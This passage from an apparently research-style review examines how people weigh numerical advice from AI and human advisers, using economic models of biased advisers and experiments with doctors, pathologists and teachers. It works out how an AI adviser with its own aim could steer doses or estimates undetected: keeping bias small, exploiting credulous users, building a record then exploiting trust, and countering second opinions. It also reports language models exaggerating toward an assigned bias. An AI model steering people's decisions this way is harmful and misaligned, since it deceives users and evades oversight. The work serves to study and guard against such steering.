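People can also come to use advice less over time for reasons unrelated to its quality. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice and never told them who had been right. The advice was always appropriate, yet people who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted it less as the rounds went on. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing the advice against one's own opinion. The decline was smaller when the AI gave no advice on some decisions. Such fatigue would weaken an AI system's ability to steer judgements, though a system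 that gave advice only occasionally might be less affected. However, people who thought they knew little tended to accept advice less when the AI was selective.

The students in Zhang's experiment received feedback after every question, when they saw the correct answer. For each 10-point rise in the accuracy they could infer from the adviser's record, they gave a chatbot's advice about 6 points more weight and a human expert's about 5 points more. Exam answers are right or wrong, so students could update the record after each question. Doctors could detect a small bias in dosing advice only if they received precise outcomes for many patients and averaged the errors, and few workplaces provide such feedback.

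### Advice from algorithms and chatbots

Psychologists have reported both algorithm aversion, in which people rely less on an algorithm than on a human, and algorithm appreciation, in which they rely on it more. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion in 2015, when they found that people avoided algorithms they had seen make mistakes. Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported algorithm appreciation in 2019. Later studies suggest that reliance depends on the task and on how much control people have. Noah Castelo and colleagues found stronger aversion on subjective tasks than on objective ones. Dietvorst's group found that people used an algorithm more when they could make small adjustments to its output. Fu and Hanaki describe a more recent experiment in which greater freedom over the final decision led people to rely too much on algorithms, even poor ones. These results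 suggest that letting a human set the final figure, which is meant as a safeguard, can also make people more willing to use the machine's number.

In the newest experiments with chatbots, labelling advice as AI or human makes little consistent difference to how people use it. Fu and Hanaki's students relied more on ChatGPT than on other students, but the comparison between ChatGPT and linguistic experts gave different results in different rounds of experiments. Zhang found no significant difference between the same advice labelled as an AI chatbot's or an expert's. In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game, the weights people gave to advice from two kinds of AI and a human expert had wide, overlapping margins of error. People's liking for AI advice also poorly predicts its influence. In the donation experiment described earlier, people preferred the language model's advice to a human's, but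 neither changed how much they gave.

Choi and colleagues provide the best estimate here of how much of an AI's lean carries through to the final decision. In spring 2024, they asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance between eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each person then saw either a fairly aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a more cautious one from GPT-4o, both produced from the same product information. About 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. Some 81 per cent of participants revised their choice, and 95 per cent of those moved towards the advice, covering about half the distance to it.

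Participants were randomly assigned to see one of the two portfolios, so the 37 per cent measures the effect of the AI's lean alone, even without knowing what each person would otherwise have chosen. The aggressive advice led to higher expected returns and more risk, but no detectable difference in the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. A reviewer who checked only that ratio would have missed the change. However, the two portfolios were both defensible but far apart, so the result is better evidence of how the choice between such recommendations affects people than of the effect of a nudge of a few per cent.

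A second opinion can dilute one system's influence. When Liu and Sinchaisri showed people recommendations from a city's AI and a personal assistant, people's final forecasts reflected weights of 0.37 on the city's AI, 0.28 on the assistant and 0.35 on their own estimate. If both systems had the same bias, perhaps because they ran on the same underlying model, that bias would carry their combined weight of 0.65. People also often skipped the second opinion when they had to type a code to get it. They obtained it in about half of the rounds with a four-character code and about a quarter with a ten-character code. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it when a code was required.

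### Advisers with a stake in high estimates

In most of these experiments, the adviser had nothing to gain from the final number. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore changed that in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Their estimators judged how much money was in jars of coins after seeing each jar briefly and from a distance, while the advisers could examine it closely. Estimators earned more for being accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed high.

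Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested higher amounts, and the estimators' guesses rose with them. When the experimenters had some of these advisers' incentives disclosed to the estimators, those advisers suggested even higher amounts. The estimators discounted the advice, but too little to offset the increase, so they were less accurate than without disclosure and their advisers earned more.

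In a 2011 follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain and colleagues examined whether advisers exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, and whether giving a warning makes them feel morally entitled to put their own interests first. They also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side helped. Other researchers have found disclosure less harmful, as in Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters's 2013 paper, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. In 2014, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that the prospect of having to disclose a conflict of interest led advisers to avoid one when they had the choice.

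It isn't clear that an AI system would feel anything like moral licence, but an adviser only needs to be able to predict a discount to offset it by exaggerating. Suppose a hospital warns its doctors that the dosing system leans high, and the weight they give its advice falls from 0.4 to 0.3. If their own estimate is 100 and the system raises its suggestion from 110 to 115, the final dose rises from 104 to 104.5. If the warning instead cut the weight to 0.2, a suggestion of 115 would produce a dose of only 103. The system could not make up the difference without drawing attention to itself, because the plausible range ends at 115.

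## Formal models of an adviser with its own aim

Economists have modelled advisers that gain from the final number, and their models show when a bias pays off and what limits it.

The simplest model is the averaging rule behind the weight of advice, w. If the adviser adds a bias b to an honest suggestion, the rule gives

final = first + w × (honest suggestion − first) + w × b

The last term is the effect of the bias, and it is the same whatever the person's initial estimate. At a weight of 0.4, a bias of 5 units adds 2 units to the final estimate.

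This assumes that w stays the same however large the bias is. Suppose instead that the doctor, whose own dose is 100, rejects some suggestions outright and gives the rest a weight of 0.4. The chance of rejection rises with the distance from 100. If the honest suggestion is 105, the average results might look like this:

| Bias | Suggestion | Chance of rejection | Average rise in the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
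| 0 | 105 | 25% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 110 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 115 | 75% | 1.5 |
| 15 | 120 | 100% | 0 |

A bias of 5 units adds only half a unit to the average dose. A bias of 10 adds nothing, because the doctor now rejects many suggestions that would have had some effect if they had been honest. The adviser therefore does best with a small bias, even if nobody audits it. The rejection rates are invented, though, and in Schultze and colleagues' experiments the shift kept growing as the advice moved further from the person's own estimate. A pattern like the one in the table would probably depend on prior knowledge, such as a doctor's familiarity with normal doses. The students in those experiments were guessing flight distances and lacked such knowledge.

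### Why a trusting listener absorbs the bias

In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, a person weights each source in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its error variance. With one adviser, this gives the ideal weight described earlier. If a doctor typically misses by 10 units and the system by 5, the system's advice gets a weight of 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8. But the weights depend on the errors the person expects, and the adviser can suggest any number. A doctor who wrongly believes the system is unbiased therefore carries 8 units of a 10-unit bias into the final estimate.

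A doctor who knew the size of the bias could subtract it from each suggestion and keep the weight of 0.8, and the bias would not affect the doctor's judgement. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) takes from earlier work the general principle that a rational listener can undo any bias they can predict.

Suspecting a bias without knowing its direction helps the doctor less. If the doctor thinks the system may have a bias of around 10 units in either direction, that uncertainty adds 100 to the adviser's variance, and the weight on its advice falls to 100 / (100 + 25 + 100), or 0.44. About 4.4 units of a 10-unit bias still reach the doctor's estimate, and the doctor makes less use of the accurate information in the system's advice.

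To learn the system's bias, the doctor has to compare its suggestions with something independent, such as patients' outcomes. The doctor's own first estimates are not enough, because if the suggestions average 6 units above them, the system could be 6 units too high or the doctor 6 units too low.

### When the listener knows the bias

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked what an adviser can credibly say to a listener who knows that their interests differ. Economists call this cheap talk, because sending a message does not itself reduce the adviser's payoff and the listener cannot verify the message.

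A listener can't trust exact numbers from an adviser with its own aim. If the listener took them at face value, the adviser would add its bias to the true number. If the listener then subtracted that bias, the adviser would add twice as much, and so on. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the adviser in effect reports only which of several ranges the number lies in.

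*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard example. The right number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The listener wants to choose that number, and the adviser wants the listener to choose a number higher by b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen number and its ideal. When the listener hears a range, the listener's best choice is the midpoint.

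The boundaries between ranges must be set so that the adviser has no reason to misreport which range the right number is in. If the right number is exactly on a boundary, the adviser must be indifferent between the two ranges, so its ideal number (the boundary plus b) must be halfway between their midpoints. Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it.

With a bias of 0.05, each range is 0.2 longer than the one below. Three ranges have lengths x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4, which must add up to 1, so x is about 0.133. The boundaries are at 0.133 and 0.467, and the listener chooses 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. Three is the maximum number of ranges, because four would need 4x + 1.2 to equal 1, which would make x negative.

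For the plausible range of 90 to 115 units, a bias of 0.05 is 1.25 units. If the right dose were equally likely to be anywhere in that range, a system with this known bias could credibly report only "below 93.3", "93.3 to 101.7" or "above 101.7". The doctor would then give 91.7, 97.5 or 108.3 units. These doses would be right on average, so the system would not have steered the average dose. In this model, the known bias still harms the patient because the doctor gets less precise information. The doctor's typical error would be about 3.2 units, compared with zero if the system could credibly report the exact dose and 7.2 with no advice.

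Hasani Balyani and colleagues also had eight language models play the adviser, in almost 40,000 messages. They gave each model the right number, its bias and the payoff rule. Unless the prompt described the ranges, the models' answers were the right number plus their bias, to almost the same extent whether the prompt stressed honesty or the model's own payoff. When the researchers told Gemini 3.5 Flash how many ranges there should be, it gave a correct range in 84 to 99 per cent of messages, so it could produce the theoretical strategy but did not use it unprompted.

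Exaggerating did not help the models, because the simulated listener had learned from past messages how to correct for it. A listener who believed the same numbers would have chosen exactly what best served the adviser's aim.

In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, an adviser reports a number and is penalised for departing from the one prescribed by imperfect rules. A heavier penalty reduces exaggeration but makes the adviser pass on more of the rules' errors. If a hospital fined a vendor whenever its system departed from a standard dosing table, the doses would follow the table more closely, even for patients the table suits badly. A penalty for misleading the listener does the opposite, making reports more informative but increasing exaggeration of a predictable kind.

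### Listeners who take numbers at face value

Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, assumed that a share α of listeners believe whatever number they hear, while the rest work out the adviser's strategy. If the possible numbers have no upper limit, there is an equilibrium in which the adviser says

message = right number + b / α

Suppose a system aims for doses 4 units too high, and half of the doctors it advises are credulous. It recommends 8 units more than the right dose. The sceptical doctors subtract 8 and give the right dose, while the credulous ones follow the recommendation and give 8 units too much. The average dose is 4 units too high, which matches the system's aim. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) prove a general version of this result in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, for advisers that care about the average response of a mixed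 audience.

As in the averaging rule, an adviser that wants to move the average by b divides b by a fraction to find how far to shift its advice. That fraction is the share of people who believe the advice, whereas in the averaging rule it is the weight each person gives the advice.

An upper limit on believable numbers interferes with this strategy. Adding 8 units to a correct dose of 100 gives a plausible 108, but adding 8 to 110 gives 118, which is above the limit. If only a tenth of the doctors were credulous, the system would have to add 40 units, and every suggestion would be implausible. Ottaviani and Squintani found that under such a limit, the adviser can still communicate the exact number when it is low, but only a coarse range when it is high.

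Their model also implies that teaching people to be sceptical may make the advice vaguer for everyone, because with fewer credulous listeners the adviser conveys exact information over a smaller part of the range. Reducing the adviser's bias avoids this side effect.

In other models too, the adviser's behaviour depends on the audience. In *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), the same sender exaggerates up to the limit of the scale when listeners are naive and reports only ranges when they correct for its strategy. Real people often fall between these types. The estimators in Cain and colleagues' coin-jar experiment discounted advice from people they knew to be biased, but not by enough.

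### When the listener can only guess at the aim

Users of an AI system often don't know whether it is biased. In 2003, John Morgan and Phillip Stocken modelled an adviser that is either honest or biased upwards. In Ottaviani and Squintani's summary of the result, high reports convey only ranges, but low reports can be fully informative because a biased adviser has no reason to imitate an honest one that is giving a low number. A doctor who suspected that a dosing system was biased upwards could therefore accept its low suggestions more readily and check the high ones.

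An adviser that gives advice repeatedly also builds a record. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) showed how an adviser becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and when it then benefits from exploiting that credibility. A good record is therefore imperfect evidence of good aims, since an adviser that plans to exploit trust later also has reason to be accurate now. An adviser that gives numbers could exploit trust gradually. Its accuracy would lead people to give its advice more weight, and it could then add a bias small enough to look like ordinary error.

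In Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), an adviser that wants the same thing as the listener still has a reason to lie, because it worries about seeming biased. If it cares enough about its reputation, its advice conveys no information. For example, an unbiased dosing system whose best estimate was 112 might suggest 105 to avoid looking like a sales tool.

Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) found, in a repeated model and in experiments, that people distrusted consistent advice as a sign of bias and revised advice as a sign of limited knowledge. People followed advice substantially more when the adviser was an algorithm. If the same holds for numerical advice, people may be less suspicious of a consistent lean from an AI system than of one from a person.

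Another branch of reputation theory predicts that experts will tell people what they already expect, because agreement makes an expert look competent. Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, tested whether listeners respond as this theory requires. Their 307 participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a jar in which 6 or 7 of the 10 balls were green. A computerised adviser, equally likely to be perfect or right only half the time, gave them a free tip. They then chose whether to buy its tip for a second draw.

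With 7 green balls, a tip of "green" should raise the probability that the adviser is perfect from 50 to 58 per cent. A tip of "blue" should lower it to 38 per cent, which makes the second tip worthless. But participants were about as likely to buy the second tip after "blue" as after "green".

In separate sessions, participants also estimated the probability that the adviser was perfect. With 7 green balls, their estimates were only 4.8 points higher after the tip "green" than after "blue". With 6, the estimates did not differ reliably. About half of the participants did not change their view of the adviser in response to its tips, yet people still tended to follow the tips.

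These results suggest that a system would gain little trust by agreeing with doctors and lose little by suggesting an unexpected dose. However, the task was abstract, the advisers had no aims, and the experimenters did not pay participants for judging the adviser accurately. In a 2024 randomised trial, Antoinette Schoar and Yang Sun found that people rated financial advice higher when it matched their own views on investing, so agreement may matter more when people already hold opinions.

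### When the client also asks a personal AI

A listener can guard against a biased adviser by seeking a second opinion, but the adviser may try to prevent this. In Thordal-Le Quement's *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, a listener pays to consult experts one after another without knowing which are biased. Biased experts imitate honest ones to discourage the listener from asking anyone else. Unexpectedly, the listener can end up worse off when there are more experts, when the experts are more trustworthy or when consulting them costs less.

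Liu and Sinchaisri considered an adviser that can predict what a client's personal AI will say but doesn't know whether the client will ask it. The adviser wants the final number to reach a target, and its best suggestion is

advice = target + (1 / r) × (target − first) + Δ × (target − personal AI's number)

Here r is the client's own error variance divided by the variance the client attributes to the adviser. The second term offsets the pull of the client's first estimate, and the third offsets the pull of the personal AI. The strength of this counteraction is

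Δ = (1 + 1 / r) × p × t / ((1 − p) × (1 + t)² + p)

where p is the probability that the client consults the personal AI. The other quantity, t, compares the personal AI's influence with the combined influence of the adviser and the client's own estimate.

Suppose the doctor's first dose is 100 and the adviser's target is 104. If the doctor never consults a personal AI and gives the advice a weight of 0.4, r is 2/3 and the adviser suggests 110, as in the earlier example. Now suppose the doctor has a personal AI that honestly suggests 100, and the doctor trusts it as much as the adviser, so t is 0.4. If the doctor always consults it, Δ is 1 and the adviser suggests 114 to reach the same target.

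If the doctor consults the personal AI half the time, the adviser's best suggestion is about 111.4. The dose is then 104.5 when the doctor doesn't consult the personal AI and 103.2 when they do. The adviser can't hit its target in both cases, so its uncertainty about whether the doctor will consult the personal AI gives the doctor some protection.

A trusted second opinion protects the doctor more, because it can force the adviser to suggest a number outside the plausible range. If the doctor always consulted the personal AI and considered it three times as precise as the adviser, the adviser would have to suggest 122. But if the personal AI suggested 104, perhaps because it shared the adviser's bias, the adviser could go back to suggesting 110.

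An extension of the model penalises the adviser for departing from a reference number. The adviser's best suggestion then lies between the reference and the number it would otherwise choose. With no personal AI and an honest reference of 100, a penalty that moved the suggestion halfway back from 110 would produce advice of 105 and a dose of 102. A reviewer who questioned departures from a trusted reference could therefore weaken steering without catching every case.

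In some rounds of their forecasting game, Liu and Sinchaisri tried a crude form of counteraction aimed at the true outcome. Without telling participants, they set the city AI's number as far from the truth as the personal assistant's, but on the opposite side. The average error was 24.9 in those rounds and 30.3 with ordinary advice. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher, so the experiment does not establish that counteraction worked.

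### Where AI advisers depart from the models

These models usually have one adviser and one listener, or an audience that hears the same message. An AI system may advise millions of people separately. Its operator could learn from their responses how often people reject advice at each distance from their own estimate, and how much weight they give the advice they don't reject, while each user sees only their own cases. Exposure would also harm the operator more, because proof of bias in one place could damage trust everywhere. For both reasons, an operator that wanted to steer users would do better with a bias too small to detect in any single case.

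Reputation can restrain an adviser only if listeners see its record. Users of an AI system usually don't share their records of its advice, so a bias that would be visible in the combined records of a thousand doctors could look like chance to each doctor. A hospital or regulator that pooled the records would be closer to the informed listener in the models.

People can learn little from even a complete record of suggestions unless they can compare the suggestions with outcomes. Bregolin and colleagues point out that volatile returns make it hard to judge the quality of an investment strategy, and that patients and doctors rarely learn how another treatment would have turned out. A doctor who never gets this feedback has no reason to rely less on a biased system, and the system's reputation does not suffer if it keeps giving biased advice.

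The models also give the adviser a fixed aim that the listener either knows or can assign a probability to. With an AI system, even the developer may not know whether it has such an aim, or whether the aim affects its answers to every kind of question. If a system inflated its suggested doses for only one manufacturer's drug, a doctor who subtracted 10 units from every suggestion would make the doses for other drugs worse.

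## Experiments that give people an AI's dose, measurement, grade or score

Professionals who know what is normal in their work might be protected from a biased adviser, or their knowledge might help only when a suggestion is obviously wrong. Researchers have given doctors, pathologists, teachers and others an AI's numerical suggestion in tasks like those they do at work, and in most of these experiments the suggestion influenced their final answers. Hardly any of the experiments controlled how wrong the suggestion was.

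### Doses with no known right answer

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treating it must decide how much fluid and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to give. Nobody knows the best doses for a given patient, and doctors often choose very different doses for the same case.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) studied these decisions with 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor worked through 16 of 24 cases on a computer and entered a dose of both drugs for each case. In some cases the doctor had no help. In others the screen showed the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a simple explanation of which patient data had counted most. The AI was a real research system trained on the records of 17,083 patients.

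Doctors who saw the AI's suggestion chose fluid doses that differed from those of unaided doctors by an average of 90 ml an hour. The difference was 85 ml for doctors who also saw an explanation, so the explanation did not increase the AI's influence. For vasopressor, the difference was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute with or without the explanation. All four differences were statistically significant. Doctors who saw their peers' doses chose doses that differed slightly less from the unaided group's (by 70 ml and 0.04 micrograms), and not significantly. But the peers had chosen different doses from the AI's, so the comparison doesn't show that doctors trust an AI more than their colleagues.

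These figures appear to be averages over all 24 cases. The wording is ambiguous because the paper introduces them directly after an example of a single patient, but a chart of the combined differences covers every case. The box plots of the spread of doses within each group are for that example patient only.

The averages also leave out direction. A dose 50 ml above the unaided average and a dose 50 ml below it both count as a difference of 50 ml, so the figures show that the AI changed prescriptions but not whether it raised or lowered them overall. Weight of advice can't be calculated either, because the doctors didn't give a dose before seeing the AI's.

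The doctors' opinions of the AI were a poor guide to its influence on them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the usefulness of its explanations at about 2, and these ratings did not match how closely they followed the explained doses. Doctors in training rated their likelihood of using such a system at 2.55 and consultants at 2.16, although its doses had just changed their prescriptions. Their attitudes to AI and years of experience barely predicted how closely they followed its doses.

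Suggesting a dose above the unaided average also made doctors' prescriptions for the same patient more varied, while suggesting one below it made them less varied. A system that nudged doses upwards might therefore make doctors disagree more, which would make the nudge harder to detect.

The doctors read short written cases, spent about 80 seconds on each, and could not watch a patient respond to treatment. The AI's doses were its real recommendations, so the experiment shows how much doctors follow such a system but not how they respond when it is wrong.

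### Extreme errors and moderate ones

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, for 228 trials in all. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw the doses that an AI supposedly recommended, and then chose again. The doctor also said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The researchers had made up the AI's recommendations so that four were safe and two unsafe for each doctor.

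Doctors said they would stop the AI's doses in 83 per cent of the trials with unsafe advice and 29 per cent of those with safe advice. Counting trials in which the doctor asked for a senior colleague's help raises the first figure to 92 per cent. The paper's abstract describes this 92 per cent as clinicians who rejected the unsafe advice, although some had only asked for a second opinion.

These rates apply to extreme errors, because Festor and colleagues defined "unsafe" as a severe overdose or underdose, such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. They acknowledge that this definition could make doctors look better at stopping bad doses than they are.

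The experiment tested no doses between safe and extreme, the range where numerical steering would happen. Doctors refused about 29 per cent of safe doses. If they can't distinguish a slightly excessive dose from a safe one, they would refuse it at the same rate, so the refusals would not alert the hospital. If they are sensitive to moderate errors, the rate would be closer to 83 per cent. The data are compatible with both possibilities.

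Doctors may say they would stop an AI's dose and still move their own towards it. Festor and colleagues calculated the weight of advice from each doctor's first and second doses and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe suggestions. On average, doctors changed their vasopressor doses by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after an unsafe suggestion and by 0.01 after a safe one. The pattern was reversed for fluids, which they changed by 40 ml an hour after unsafe suggestions and 80 ml after safe ones. Second opinions offered some protection, because the doctors most influenced by the unsafe doses tended to ask for one, but they would have less reason to ask after a moderate error.

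Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the 38 doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that these doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the dose was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. The screen also showed four explanations, which each drew about 94 looks in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but the study was too small to confirm this difference. The doctors also did not look significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor after an unsafe dose.

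This suggests that the doctors recognised an unsafe dose mainly from the number rather than by checking it against the explanation or the patient's data. A dose only 10 per cent too high would look ordinary and might not get even that extra attention.

A moderate error would also be hard to notice because doctors disagree with each other. Among the doctors with eye-tracking data, the typical first dose of fluid was 217 ml an hour away from the group's average for that patient, much more than the AI-related differences of 80 to 90 ml in the two experiments.

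A small study of pharmacists hints at how experts treat mild disagreement with an AI. *Discrepancy between perceptions and acceptance of clinical decision support Systems* (Liu, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 13 pharmacists at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital. Each pharmacist chose a dose of the antibiotic vancomycin for eight patients and then saw an AI's recommendation. The two doses differed in 88 of the 104 cases, and the pharmacists kept their own in 69 of those.

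In the other 19 cases the pharmacists were willing to change their dose, mainly because the AI's was close to it. One was more likely to use a recommendation "if it was just a little bit off". Another talked about splitting the difference if the doses were similar. This is the reverse of what Schultze and colleagues found with students, who ignored near advice most often, and closer to the model in which doctors reject distant advice and a small bias works best. The interviews can't show which is right, because they involved few people and recorded what the pharmacists said they would do.

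Tests of dosing systems can accept a wide range of doses. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients with and without an AI's help. The researchers counted a dose as agreeing with an expert panel's if it changed the patient's insulin in the same direction and was within 20 per cent of the panel's dose. If the panel would raise a patient's dose from 70 units to 100, any dose from 80 to 120 would count as agreement. A system that suggested 110 for every such patient would score perfectly on this measure. The researchers also measured the average size of the errors, but this would reveal the excess only if the system's errors were otherwise small.

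### Measurements and estimates of risk

Before testing a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts saw the same images again with an AI's estimate. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

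The researchers measured the AI's influence with an index related to the weight of advice:

index = |final − first| / (|final − AI's estimate| + |final − first|)

The average was 0.51. The index equals the weight of advice when the final estimate lies between the expert's first estimate and the AI's, but it stays positive even when the expert moves away from the AI's estimate. Suppose an expert first says 40 per cent, sees the AI's 50 and then says 36. The weight of advice is −0.4, but the index is 4 / (14 + 4), or about 0.22.

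The index can also count ordinary variation over the two-week gap as the AI's influence. An expert might say 40 per cent one day and 44 per cent two weeks later without any advice, and the index would count that change if the AI had said 50. Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression, which gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the expert's first estimate 0.55. The regression is probably a better guide, although its weight for the AI could still be too high, because an expert who corrected an earlier slip would often have moved towards a fairly accurate AI's estimate anyway.

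Under time pressure, the index rose from 0.48 to 0.54, and the regression weight on the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48. The difference is modest, but it suggests that an AI system would have somewhat more influence in a hurried workplace. However, a ten-second countdown imperfectly imitates the pressure of a long queue of samples.

The AI's advice reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. The AI led an expert from the wrong side to the right one in 29 cases, and from the right side to the wrong one in 38, or about 7 per cent of all the AI-assisted estimates. An AI can therefore make a professional's estimates more accurate on average and still cause more wrong decisions than it prevents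 when a decision depends on a threshold.

A small bias would do most of its harm near this threshold. If the true figure is 23 per cent and an AI's influence raises the estimate to 26, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and wrongly conclude that a mutation is absent. Raising an estimate from 60 to 63 would have no such effect.

The experiment used a working AI system whose estimates were very accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for the rest. The regression weight on the AI's estimate was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts may have recognised some of the poor advice, but this comparison exaggerates their skill. The cases with better AI advice include many in which the expert's first estimate was unusually poor. Even without help, a second attempt in those cases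 would probably have been closer to the truth, and so closer to the AI's estimate.

More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, whereas experience made little difference among doctors prescribing for sepsis. A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that experience gives only partial protection. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. The wrong suggestions placed mammograms in the wrong category, which can change a patient's treatment, so the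 experiment doesn't measure how radiologists respond to a slight numerical shift.

*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* was a larger test, with about 3,500 real heart scans after poor images were excluded. It examined measurements of the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Either an AI or a sonographer, the specialist who takes the ultrasound images, made the first measurement. A cardiologist then set the final figure and could not tell whose measurement it was based on.

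The cardiologists changed the initial figure by more than 5 percentage points in 16.8 per cent of the AI's cases and 27.2 per cent of the sonographers'. Some of this greater acceptance of the AI's figures was probably warranted, because the final figures in the AI group were also closer to an earlier cardiologist's independent reading, with an average difference of 6.29 points compared with 7.23 in the sonographers' group. But if a future version of such a system read 2 or 3 points too high, the excess would be smaller than both the changes the trial counted as substantial and the usual difference between two readings of the same heart.

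None of this shows how professionals' responses change as the AI's number moves further from their own. The best evidence on that comes from *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), in which 157 UK family doctors estimated the risk of bowel cancer for 20 hypothetical patients. After each estimate, the doctors saw the estimate from QCancer, an established risk calculator, and could revise their answer.

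The average weight of advice was 0.54, well above the 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found across earlier advice experiments. The doctors ignored the calculator in 29 per cent of cases, adopted its number in 27 per cent, and settled near the midpoint between its number and their own in only 12 per cent. Half of the doctors were told how the calculator worked and how accurate it was, but this made no significant difference to how far they moved towards its number.

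The first estimates were 16.5 percentage points away from the calculator's on average, and the doctors moved 10.2 points towards it. The researchers fitted a curve to this relationship. If d is the advice distance in percentage points, the extra movement for each additional point of distance is approximately

0.78 − 0.004 × d

When the calculator's estimate is 10 points from a doctor's own, another point of distance adds about 0.74 points of movement towards the calculator, compared with about 0.62 at 40 points. These doctors therefore did not start to dismiss the calculator when its estimate was further from their own, and they moved at least as much per point for the smallest gaps as for the largest. The students in Schultze and colleagues' experiments responded much less to small gaps. This contrast is uncertain, however, because a simple curve fitted to distances of all sizes can miss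 a sharp drop close to zero.

If this relationship also held for the calculator's errors, a reading 2 points too high would raise a doctor's estimate by about 1.5 points. The experiment doesn't test this, because the advice was genuine and most of the gap between the two numbers probably came from the doctors' own errors. But if both numbers are believable, a doctor who sees a gap of 10 points can't tell which one is wrong. That gives some reason to expect doctors to follow a believable error much as they follow a correction.

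Changes in the number often did not change the decision. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022) reports that the same doctors changed how inclined they were to refer the patient to a specialist in 26 per cent of cases, but reversed their decision in only 3 per cent. A small bias in a risk estimate would therefore matter most for patients whom the doctor was already close to referring. Any change in a dose, by contrast, changes what the patient receives.

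### Grades, risk scores and credit ratings

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether people let an error stand more often when they think an AI made it. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise graded 5 out of 10 and said that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI. A list beside the exercise marked each of its five answers as right or wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers and a fair grade of 8, so the 5 was too harsh. The others saw one with a single right answer and a fair grade of 2, so the 5 was too lenient.

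When the grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades differed from the fair grade by an average of 1.58 points under the AI label and 1.38 points under the human label. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. When the grade was too lenient, the gap was 1.81 points under the AI label and 1.93 under the human label, but the difference was not significant.

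The recommended grade may have had a larger effect than the label. If every teacher facing the harsh grade had answered between 5 and 8, the average would have been about 6.4 under the AI label and 6.6 under the human label. The teachers would then have left around half of a 3-point error in place, although the list of right and wrong answers made the fair grade easy to work out. But no group graded the exercise without a recommendation, and some teachers may have thought that four correct answers out of five deserved less than 8.

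The difference between harsh and lenient errors is also uncertain. A combined analysis found it statistically significant, but the estimate for lenient grades was imprecise. For those grades, the AI label could have narrowed the gap by as much as 0.63 points or widened it by as much as 0.41, and that range includes the effect found for harsh grades.

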